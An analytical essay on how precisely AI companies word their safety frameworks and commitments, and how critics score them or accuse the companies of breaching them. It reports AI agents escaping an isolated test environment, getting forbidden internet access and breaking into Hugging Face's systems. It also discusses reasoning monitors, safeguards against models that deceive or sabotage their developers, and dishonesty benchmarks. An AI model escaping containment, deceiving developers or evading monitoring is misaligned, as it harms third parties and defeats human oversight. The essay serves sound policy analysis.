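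The best evidence on how vague commitments work in practice is an attempt to score the eight voluntary commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the text did not provide "decidable criteria", so they broke it into 30 yes-or-no indicators and wrote a standard for each. Two of them separately scored every company, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. If they had chosen yes or no at random, they would have agreed on about half. Wang and colleagues name the ambiguous wording as a core source of disagreement, together with differences in how much detail companies published. Nobody ran the same exercise on precise commitments, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement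 came from vagueness alone.

One indicator was whether a company protects children. Meta earned the point for its partnerships with two child-protection organisations, even though its platforms also use end-to-end encryption, which hides child sexual exploitation from anyone trying to detect it. Wang and colleagues knew this, but they had decided to credit any constructive step, even where the company also did something contradictory, because they could not weigh the two using the text. Both Meta's partnerships and a decision to replace them with another programme could count as "protecting children". On this evidence the second premise is roughly true, if "almost any conduct" means almost anything that a large company is likely to do.

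Specific text does not always rule conduct out. xAI wrote in its draft framework that safeguards are adequate "only if" its Grok model scores within stated thresholds on certain benchmarks. Collman and colleagues called the sentence "precise, correct", but added that it guarantees almost nothing. The safeguards could be inadequate even if Grok met the thresholds, because "only if" makes meeting them necessary but not sufficient.

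Schauer, in the *NYU Law Review*, recounts another exception from the legal theorist Lon Fuller's reply to Hart. Suppose some patriots want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it is doubtful that the rule was ever aimed at memorials. Similarly, if a company promises to publish test results within seven days and publishes them on the eighth, a critic can prove a breach that hardly matters. Some of the additional criticism that specific wording attracts may therefore be trivial.

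### What outsiders can check

The fourth premise is the weakest if critics are accusing a company of breaking a commitment. Many triggers depend on tests that a company runs privately, and it may not publish the pass marks, as with OpenAI's debugging test for Astra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because public information is scarce and no standard external audits exist. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* goes further and calls unverified self-reporting the only accountability mechanism for voluntary commitments.

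Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they scored companies on the promise to protect model weights. Eleven of the sixteen companies got zero, which meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence. A company with excellent security could have scored zero because it kept the details secret. Most of the White House commitments did not require companies to publish anything, so more exact wording about security would have solved the problem only if it also required disclosure.

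A promise to publish is much easier to check, because anyone can see whether the document has been published. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a forum post from May 2024, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-4o model without the "scorecard" of test results that it had promised.

Critics of a threshold or a weakened clause need only published documents. Critics of a test's validity need access to the test itself, which is only sometimes public. Collman and colleagues could question what the MASK benchmark measures because researchers had published it, but nobody outside a company can examine its private tests that way. Specific wording therefore helps critics of the rule more reliably than it helps critics of the company's conduct.

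Outsiders may be unable to hold a company to account even when the facts are public. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that when OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in 2024 and senior safety researchers left, this triggered no accountability mechanism. Outsiders could see what had happened but had no forum in which to make OpenAI answer for it.

### Who bothers to look

The Seoul post said that, as far as its writer could tell, people paid "almost no attention" to what the frameworks said or to whether companies followed them. In the writer's view, public discussion covered only the fact that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety plans and other companies didn't, and people might not notice if a company published a basically meaningless one. This is one person's impression from a time when few frameworks existed. Several systematic reviews have appeared since, but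 Coggins and colleagues wrote in 2025 that OpenAI's April framework had received little attention from researchers, despite its importance.

Reading frameworks well is slow work, and Alaga and colleagues warned that the expertise it requires is scarce. They suggested that groups of experts, preferably more than 20 people, grade the frameworks. The White House commitments were vague but attracted scrutiny anyway, because famous companies had made them to a president. On the first anniversary, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues published a fuller assessment a year later.

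Precision might still give people a reason to check commitments, since a clear failure makes a better story than a debatable one. Ranking Digital Rights, a group that scores technology and telecommunications companies on how they respect users' rights, offers some support. Wang and colleagues cite a study of its 2018 index that drew on internal documents and interviews with companies and campaign groups. The study found that the index gave social movements newsworthy information that was easy to understand. But outsiders created that precision by writing the indicators themselves.

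### Evidence that would test the argument

Counting the criticisms of precise and vague frameworks would be a misleading test of this argument. Substantive criticism has to identify a clause, so a framework with forty definite clauses would draw more of it than one with four, even if readers were equally unhappy with both. Selection effects are a bigger problem, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published detailed frameworks early and are also among the most closely watched companies in the industry. Collman and colleagues were short of time and devoted most of their analysis to Anthropic and DeepMind because they thought those two frameworks were stronger. Causation could also run the other way, if companies that expect close scrutiny write more exact policies.

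A better test would follow one company as it changes one clause. If objections to that clause increased once it became definite, while attention to the rest of the document stayed about the same, this would support the argument. It would count against the argument if precise policies from obscure companies drew little comment, or if criticism rose and fell with product launches and scandals whatever the wording. It would also count against the argument if critics objected to vague clauses in as much detail as definite ones, or concentrated on the companies that said least. Wang and colleagues' scores partly fit that last pattern. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, and OpenAI highest, at 83%, in a system that gave credit only for what companies had published. But all sixteen companies had signed broadly the same text, so the scores reflect differences in disclosure and conduct rather than in wording.

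When a company loosens a clause, critics may protest loudly, and a simple count would record this as vague wording drawing criticism. But their complaint depends on the older, more exact version, which they can use to see what the company has given up. What critics say about the loose clause a year or two later would be more informative.

Researchers could also compare clauses within one document, which would hold the company's fame constant. In a small example of this, the writer of the Seoul post went through the eight paragraphs of the summit commitments and noted which companies already complied. The writer could say something about particular companies on risk assessment, thresholds, safeguards and what to do when a threshold is reached. Two paragraphs, which promised to keep investing in the ability to carry out the earlier paragraphs and to adhere to them, got only the remark "Too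 meta to evaluate". This fits the argument, but these were one person's quick notes, and both paragraphs are about other paragraphs, which may have put the writer off as much as any vagueness. A fairer comparison would use two clauses on the same subject, one exact and one loose.

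## How specific the published frameworks are

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, has produced the most detailed measurement of how specific the frameworks are. Its researchers, Stelling and colleagues, scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

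A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the matter, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 25% if it covers it partially with sparse detail, and 50% if it has a structured approach with important gaps. The remaining scores are 75%, 90% and 100%. Firmer wording scores higher, so "we will" earns more than "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance. Two others then checked all the results for consistency.

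Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and G42, an Emirati company, at 24%. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, according to a disclosure in the study. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%, which lies between "barely acknowledged" and "partially addressed". Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best-scoring provision on every criterion from its rivals would score 54%, three times the median.

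These totals measure specificity only roughly. Many criteria are about whether a framework includes a practice at all, such as internal audit, for which seven companies scored zero. A short framework can therefore score badly even if every sentence in it is exact. The totals also don't measure whether a practice is any good, so a company can earn high marks for defining a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. Anthropic's score is also out of date, because it applies to version 2.2 of the company's policy, from May 2025, and version 3.4 was out by July 2026.

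### Exact about procedure, vague about risk

The scores on individual criteria are more useful here than the totals.

| What a framework could settle | Highest score | The other companies |
|---|---|---|
| How often the company tests its models | 100% (Anthropic) | Seven of the twelve score 10% or below |
| How secure the model weights must be, in words | 90% (G42) | Most score below 50% |
| How the company decides whether to go ahead | 75% (six companies) | Ten of the twelve score at least 50% |
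| When it will halt development | 50% (four companies) | The other eight score 25% or below |
| How much risk it will accept | 22% (Meta) | Only OpenAI and xAI also exceed 10% |
| A measurable standard for misuse safeguards | 10% | Nobody scores higher |

Some companies describe their procedures quite exactly, but none specifies exactly how much danger it will tolerate. Naver tests its models every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold. Amazon devotes almost three pages to security and names the encryption standards it uses.

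Eight of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or below for numerical risk thresholds, typically because they used undefined phrases like "meaningful uplift". OpenAI's one-fifth figure for faster AI research was a rare exception. Stelling and colleagues suggest a possible measurable standard for misuse safeguards: jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, must succeed less than 1% of the time. No framework contains such a rule. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) similarly criticises Anthropic's requirements for level 3 models as "high-level outcomes" without measurable protocols.

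A risk tolerance is the most risk a company is willing to accept, ideally expressed as both a severity and a probability. xAI sets the severity at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company gives a probability. A reader knows roughly which disasters xAI wants to prevent, but not whether it would release a model with a one in a hundred chance of causing one, or only one in a million.

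Some of this vagueness probably reflects ignorance. Security teams can borrow established methods from ordinary cybersecurity, but nobody can reliably calculate how likely a model is to cause a biological attack. The scores fit this explanation. The imaginary company that copied its rivals' best provisions would reach 75% on governance, where other industries offer models to follow, but only 39% on risk analysis. Ignorance is a weaker explanation for vagueness about jailbreaks, because a company could measure their success rate today, though the result would depend on which attacks it tried.

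Some of the most exact provisions come from companies that few people watch. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the leading five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, but also that less prominent developers may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. If so, exact promises become harder to make as more people read them, though the study doesn't test this.

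Google DeepMind scored 20% and Meta 21%, whereas AI Lab Watch gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their focus on explicit commitments, since DeepMind's framework relies more heavily on discretionary phrases, many of which were new.

### How Google DeepMind's wording changed

Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks while SaferAI was scoring them. xAI changed several commitments from "would" to "may". Google DeepMind (2025) had published version 2.0 in February, and its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) followed in September.

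| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster AI research | Progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Help with major cyberattacks | Cuts the resources needed by "an order of magnitude or more" | Gives "sufficient uplift" to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Who reviews the company's response | Bodies "such as" three named councils | The "appropriate governance function" |
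| Safety case after release | "Will be updated" | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
| If safeguards may not be enough | The plan "may involve" putting work on hold | No equivalent sentence |

A safety case is a written argument that a company has reduced a model's risks to an acceptable level.

The first row shows the clearest loss of precision. Suppose AI progress in 2025 was twice as fast as in 2020–2024, and in 2026 it speeds up by another half. Progress would then be three times as fast as in 2020–2024, well past the 2x mark, but only 1.5 times as fast as in 2025, which the company could plausibly deny is "substantial". "Historical rates" could mean either baseline. The old figure was only an example, as the "e.g." shows, but it gave critics a number to ask about. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a report on a later model, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D".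 A reader with version 2.0 could ask whether that means progress is less than twice as fast as in 2020–2024. The newer wording gives no figure for comparison.

Version 3.0 no longer names the three councils, but the change is smaller than it looks because version 2.0 introduced them with "such as", which left Google free to use other bodies. Version 2.0 also left the approval of safety cases to an unnamed "appropriate corporate governance body". Version 3.0 did drop one firm promise, that the AGI Safety Council would periodically review how the company was implementing the framework. In November 2025, two months after version 3.0 came out, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) still listed the three councils, citing version 2.0.

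Version 3.0 omits the sentence in the last row, which Collman and colleagues criticised for its use of "may". Critics of the new version can still object that the company has no rule about pausing, but they would have to go back to the old version to find a clause to quote.

Stelling and colleagues list only the changes that lowered the company's scores, but version 3.0 is more exact in other places. Google DeepMind promised to update the framework at least once a year, instead of "as appropriate". It also said it would assess each new frontier model for its first external release. It changed one threshold from automating "the AI R&D pipeline" to automating the work of any Google research team that focuses on improving AI capabilities, which is easier to picture and perhaps to test. On the whole, Google DeepMind became more exact about procedure, where the industry's frameworks are strongest,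 but vaguer about danger, where they are weakest.

The losses may have innocent explanations. Stelling and colleagues raise the possibility that Google DeepMind learned its old thresholds were badly set, or that it simplified the public document while improving its internal procedures. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), who announced version 3.0 for the company, called it the company's "most comprehensive approach yet", and it did add a new risk area, harmful manipulation. Some of the detail may also have moved inside the company. Version 3.0 defines dangerous help with weapons by "reference scenarios", and Google DeepMind says it has developed specific scenarios for each risk area. If those are detailed, its staff may now have a more exact rule than before, while outsiders have a less exact one. The "2x" figure may also have been impossible to apply, because the speed of AI progress is so hard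 to measure.

Outsiders can't tell which of these explanations is right, because version 3.0 gives the dates of the earlier versions but not what changed or why. Awkwardly, version 2.0 had listed "greater precision in risk modeling" among its aims for future versions.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) came out on 17 April 2026 and was still the newest edition the company listed in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). This later version doesn't restore the lost detail. It keeps the phrases "historical rates" and "appropriate governance function", and its new governance section describes responsibilities as "clearly defined" without naming anyone who holds them. Version 3.1 does have a change log, which lists six changes but omits at least one. The earlier promise that the framework "will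 be updated" at least once a year is now a promise that it "will be reviewed".

Version 3.1 also adds a lower set of thresholds, for risks of "significant but not severe" harm, and a security standard called Security Level 2+. The standard includes concrete examples, such as background checks and a team that can respond to incidents at any hour. But Google only recommends it for models that cross certain thresholds, and can accept weaker security if it judges this adequate, for instance because rivals protect similar models no better.

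In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI staff member welcomed both additions and then criticised the wording clause by clause. The reviewer asked what separates significant harm from severe harm, which tests would show that a model is stealthy enough to undermine human control, and who at Google can block a release. On these clauses the reviewer could only ask for more detail, because someone who doesn't know where a threshold lies can't argue that it is too high. This is only one review, but it suggests that vague wording may affect what critics can say more than whether they say anything.

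### How reviewers score a vague promise

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. Anthropic got a B− for its framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The other four companies have no published framework. Of these, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

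Five companies appear in both studies, and their order is the same except that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places. This agreement is weaker evidence because the index took its indicators for frameworks from SaferAI, which also provided evidence. A separate panel of seven experts assigned the grades, though not all of them graded every area. The index found that thresholds are "rarely quantitative" and says this leaves the public little opportunity to scrutinise what evidence would lead a company to strengthen its safeguards. This is close to the argument that specific wording makes criticism possible, but the index does not test it.

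The panel could easily grade vague frameworks because its method didn't require precise wording. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Future of Life Institute averaged the grades and kept individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed about the exact frameworks but disagreed about the vague ones. The grades also reflect more than the frameworks' wording. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no framework to read, but reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams.

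SaferAI's researchers could score vague clauses too, since vagueness can lower a score. If a company promises "appropriate safeguards" without saying what is appropriate, a rater can mark it down for the omission without having to define the term. Raters can still disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this is more likely when the language is ambiguous. They revised the scores until few disagreements remained and published their reasons, but they don't report how often the raters initially disagreed.

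Wang and colleagues assessed whether companies had kept the White House commitments. Deciding whether a company has kept a vague promise is much harder than marking the promise down for being vague, and their raters often disagreed, even with indicators written for the purpose.

This difference helps explain why OpenAI scored 83% on the White House commitments but only 33% on SaferAI's assessment, which compared a single document with the standards of much older industries. Neither figure measures how safely OpenAI behaves. A company with careful staff and a thin framework would score lower on SaferAI's criteria than one that published detailed promises and ignored them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't tell these companies apart without independent audits.

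None of the three studies can show that exact wording attracts scrutiny. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute treat measurable commitments as better ones, so a precise framework will tend to score higher whether or not anybody else reads it. SaferAI also fixed the amount of scrutiny in advance, and Cohere's and OpenAI's frameworks each received 65 scores. The reasons for those scores might be more revealing, because they run to more than 100,000 words, enough for someone to check whether the raters made more pointed objections to exact clauses than to loose ones in the same framework. But the raters set out to suggest an improvement for every score, which ordinary critics have no reason to do.

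## Accusations that a company broke its own policy

Reviewers can score a framework by reading it, but to accuse a company of breaking it, they also need evidence of what the company did, and much of that evidence has to come from the company. In 2026 critics twice accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework. Both accusations were about cybersecurity, and each relied on a few words in the same table of the framework.

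### The safeguards missing from GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the rating was a precaution. The company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity benchmarks.

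For models at this level, OpenAI requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards protect against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work, rather than a user who misuses it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released the model without them. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group argued that OpenAI had therefore also broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

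OpenAI replied that the duty didn't apply. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a long operation, such as a cyberattack, with no human directing it. OpenAI did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

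The framework's table lists the risk at each threshold in one column and the safeguards in another. The words "in conjunction with" appear only in the risk column, in a sentence about models that might get round OpenAI's monitoring, and the safeguards column has no such condition. OpenAI's reading has some basis, because a safeguard is normally meant to address the risk listed next to it. But the framework also lists arguments that OpenAI could use in a safeguards report to show that it has a misaligned model under control, and one is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. This suggests that if OpenAI believes a model lacks autonomy, it should still write the report and defend that claim there.

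The critics have the better argument on the text alone. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, also found the wording unambiguous, though Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project and is not neutral.

The accusation was much easier to make because OpenAI admitted in the system card that its monitoring of internal use worked only after the fact, and so wasn't good enough for a safeguards report. When the framework came out in April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed its attention to misalignment inside the company but complained that OpenAI hadn't said how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. The framework is also loose about what "High standard" means, so if OpenAI had declared its monitoring adequate, critics would have struggled to prove otherwise.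 Because OpenAI admitted the monitoring fell short, the dispute was only about whether the duty applied.

Whether OpenAI had broken its policy depended on how autonomous the model was, which outsiders could not determine. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies, such as the benchmark TerminalBench. The other evidence in the system card was mixed. Testers at CAISI, a US government centre for AI standards, saw the model reach novel results on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in one suite of multi-stage attack scenarios. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the proxy results, but critics could not examine those experts' reasoning.

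OpenAI also treated two uncertainties differently. It could not tell whether the model was High for cybersecurity, so it assumed the model was. It could not reliably measure long-range autonomy either, but it assumed the model fell short. OpenAI could respond that the model had passed the cybersecurity benchmarks and had not shown autonomy on the proxies. Even so, the assumption about autonomy removed a duty that the assumption about cybersecurity had created.

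No public ruling on the accusation seems to have followed. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Nolan's next article on the subject, in late July, recounts the dispute but mentions no decision. OpenAI had promised to clarify its meaning in a future version of the framework, which it was still working on in mid-August. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a disagreement before a company releases a model.

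### Hugging Face and the meaning of "Critical"

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible. KQED reported in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report the breach. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed such failures, though others may have had them too. Critics can compare a company's framework only with the incidents they hear about, so a company that discloses more gives them more grounds for accusations.

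The critics turned to the exact wording of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which a model can reach by either of two routes:

- it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention";
- it can devise "novel strategies" for attacking "hardened targets" and carry them out from start to finish, when its instructions contain "only a high level desired goal".

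A model that meets either condition triggers OpenAI's promise to "halt further development". In Nolan (2026), Calvin said the unreleased model in the attack looked "awfully like" one that met the definition, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the models would cross the threshold on "a plain reading". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked.

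Johnston also saw how OpenAI could dispute this conclusion. The first route requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in this attack qualified. A model might also have to show it could break into the core of a computer's operating system. The phrase could mean only that the model isn't limited to minor flaws, but read strictly it requires an example at every level of severity, which a single attack is unlikely to provide, however much damage it does.

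However, the phrase applies only to the first route, and the two routes are joined by "or", so a model that fell short on severity could still be Critical by the second. The table compares both routes with what later became public, mostly on 26 August, when OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. The last column gives replies that the wording would allow. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical.

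| Words in the definition | Evidence for the critics | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| "of all severity levels" (first route) | The models exploited several previously unknown flaws | Those flaws may not have covered every level |
| "many hardened real-world critical systems" (first route) | The models broke into Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own | Two companies may not be "many", and a site for sharing datasets may not be "critical" |
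| "novel strategies" (second route) | OpenAI called this the first known unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents | OpenAI also compared the agents' behaviour to that of traditional attackers |
| "hardened targets" (second route) | OpenAI wrote that the agents had attacked "hardened production environments" | Little |
| "only a high level desired goal" (second route) | Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face | They were working on specific test problems |
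| "model" (both routes) | One internal model drove most of the attack | Hundreds of agents pooled their work |

The last two replies are the most interesting, because the definition seems to describe one model with one instruction. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, counted about 700 agents that took part in the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), pooling their work gave the agents abilities well beyond those of any single one. The framework doesn't specify whether the threshold is about what one agent can do alone or what the model can do when a company runs many copies, as companies routinely do. The attack may not show that the model was Critical on the first reading, but the case is much stronger on the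 second. Forlini also notes that OpenAI left the agents' exact prompt out of its technical report, so outsiders can't check how general their goal was.

OpenAI's summary of that report gives no rating for the internal model. The company had said on 7 August that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, was only High. In its framework, OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", and it never intended to release the internal model, so it can argue that it did not have to publish a rating. Outsiders now know in some detail what the model did, but not whether the Safety Advisory Group classified it as Critical or even considered the question.

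They also couldn't see whether development had stopped. Calvin had asked if OpenAI planned to have Critical safeguards in place "before proceeding further". The technical report shows that OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model on 25 July, the day Nolan's article appeared, and did the same for models derived from it. OpenAI therefore did roughly what its framework requires for a Critical model, without publicly saying that the model was Critical.

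It is harder to settle when the duty to halt began, because the framework doesn't specify whether it starts when a model gains Critical abilities or when OpenAI finds out. OpenAI learned only on 20 July, a week after the attack's peak, that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signals that the company missed. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff investigated another alert about the same series of tests and advised that there was no need to stop the run. If the model already had Critical abilities by then, a strict reader could say that the duty began in June. OpenAI could answer that it can act on a threshold only once it knows that a model has crossed it.

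The attack also revived the February dispute. Johnston said that the model "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now". OpenAI could hardly repeat its earlier answer, because the model's agents had worked for days without human direction. It could instead argue that the same clause covers only "large-scale internal deployment", since only a few OpenAI staff used the internal model, according to the technical report. But the framework again doesn't specify what to count, so a critic could point to the 1,200 agents that METR and Redwood found communicating with one another.

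OpenAI acknowledged that the systems it uses to monitor models' reasoning were not running on these tests. It estimated that the current version of those systems would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This suggests that the critics had picked a safeguard that mattered, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its policy in February, when it released a different model.

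CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. A subpoena might produce the documents that critics lack, such as the agents' prompt or the Safety Advisory Group's assessment, though the public may not get to read them.

### Astra and the promise to halt

OpenAI paused some of its work in August because of Astra, a model that it says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, in almost the same words it had used in February about High capability in GPT-5.3-Codex. In February, it gave the model a High rating because it could not rule that capability out. If it had done the same with Astra, the model would have counted as Critical from 7 August and the promise to halt would have applied immediately.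 Instead, OpenAI said that Astra "may" meet the threshold, and rated it Critical only on 1 September.

Some of the framework's wording also supports this. A separate section covers models that have reached Critical capability or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. It calls for extra safeguards during development but doesn't mention a halt. OpenAI's partial pause fits that section fairly closely. The company held back some of the work on Astra and, for two weeks, stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. A critic who quotes the table can say that a partial pause is not a halt, while OpenAI can quote the other section and say that it did what it promised.

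Outsiders learned about the pause from OpenAI and could not measure it themselves. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that "a significant number of workloads" were still paused and that the new standards had caused great cost and delay. It didn't say what share of the work on Astra had stopped, so readers could not tell whether the pause was nearly complete or affected only a few experiments.

OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Critics can't call the delay a breach, because OpenAI had said only that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but they can fairly say that a model became Critical before the update was finished. OpenAI was already preparing a broad release of Astra when it rated the model Critical, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's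 most powerful cyber capabilities*, though only a limited group of testers would get the strongest cyber capabilities. The framework allows such a release if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides whether they do.

OpenAI asked California to make part of its own new approach compulsory. It wanted SB 53 to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The company had lobbied against the bill a year earlier.

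### Promised documents, dates and numbers

Some accusations need much less interpretation. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Nolan (2025) noted in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the company had promised at the Seoul summit the year before to disclose what its models could do and to be transparent about its risk assessments. Anyone could see that no report had appeared. xAI did not answer Nolan's questions, but it could have replied that the commitment set no date for disclosures about a particular model and made exceptions for risk and commercial secrecy. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, wondered whether xAI had done the tests properly and whether the results called for more safeguards,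 which outsiders had no way to find out.

Nolan adds that Google and OpenAI, which had also signed the Seoul commitments, had released models before publishing the system cards for them. The dates were public, so nobody could deny the delay. The companies could still say that publishing late kept their promise, because they had agreed to publish information but hadn't said they would do so by the day of release. A precise deadline would have ruled out that defence, but outsiders still wouldn't have known whether a company had finished its tests before the release.

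The Seoul signatories did accept a deadline of February 2025 for the frameworks themselves. xAI published a draft that month, but Gallagher says it consisted largely of placeholders and a fuller version appeared only in August, six months late. xAI could cite the draft as evidence that it had met the deadline. The commitment required frameworks to contain thresholds, which gave critics some basis for rejecting the draft, but it set no standard for how complete the thresholds had to be.

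According to Gallagher, the August version of xAI's policy said that the company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replied that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when it acts by itself, as coding models often do. Because the policy gave a number, the score was clearly over the limit, and the argument was about which models the limit covered. Outsiders could not tell whether xAI had exempted coding models before or after it knew the score.

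Google faced a similar accusation in February 2026 over an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. Google had promised in its framework to run new safety tests when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. "Material" is vague, but it is hard to read it as excluding such a jump. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing tests covered it, and later said that it had done additional tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, but only Google knew whether it had.

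In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. In May 2024, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team responsible had never received anything close to that share and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said when he left that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

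The 20% figure made the accusation easy to understand, but the rest of the sentence made it hard to prove. OpenAI had not promised 20% in any particular year, so it could provide very little until 2026, make up the difference by July 2027 and still keep its word. The amount also depends on how much computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. If that has grown tenfold since then, the pledge is only 2% of the current total.

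It is also unclear what counts as alignment work. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring systems added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models they monitor. OpenAI might count this monitoring towards the pledge, while a critic might say that monitoring a model is not the same as aligning it. To check the promise when it falls due, outsiders would need to know how much computing power OpenAI had secured in 2023 and how much it has spent on alignment since.

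## Criticism of the threshold or the test itself

When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in 2025, critics accused the company of exceeding its own limit on dishonest answers. They could also criticise the limit itself, and that criticism would apply even if xAI had stayed within it.

### What xAI's honesty limit measured

In the framework it published on 20 August, xAI (2025) accepted the risk of deploying a model if its dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". This was the company's only numerical limit for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct an AI system or shut it down.

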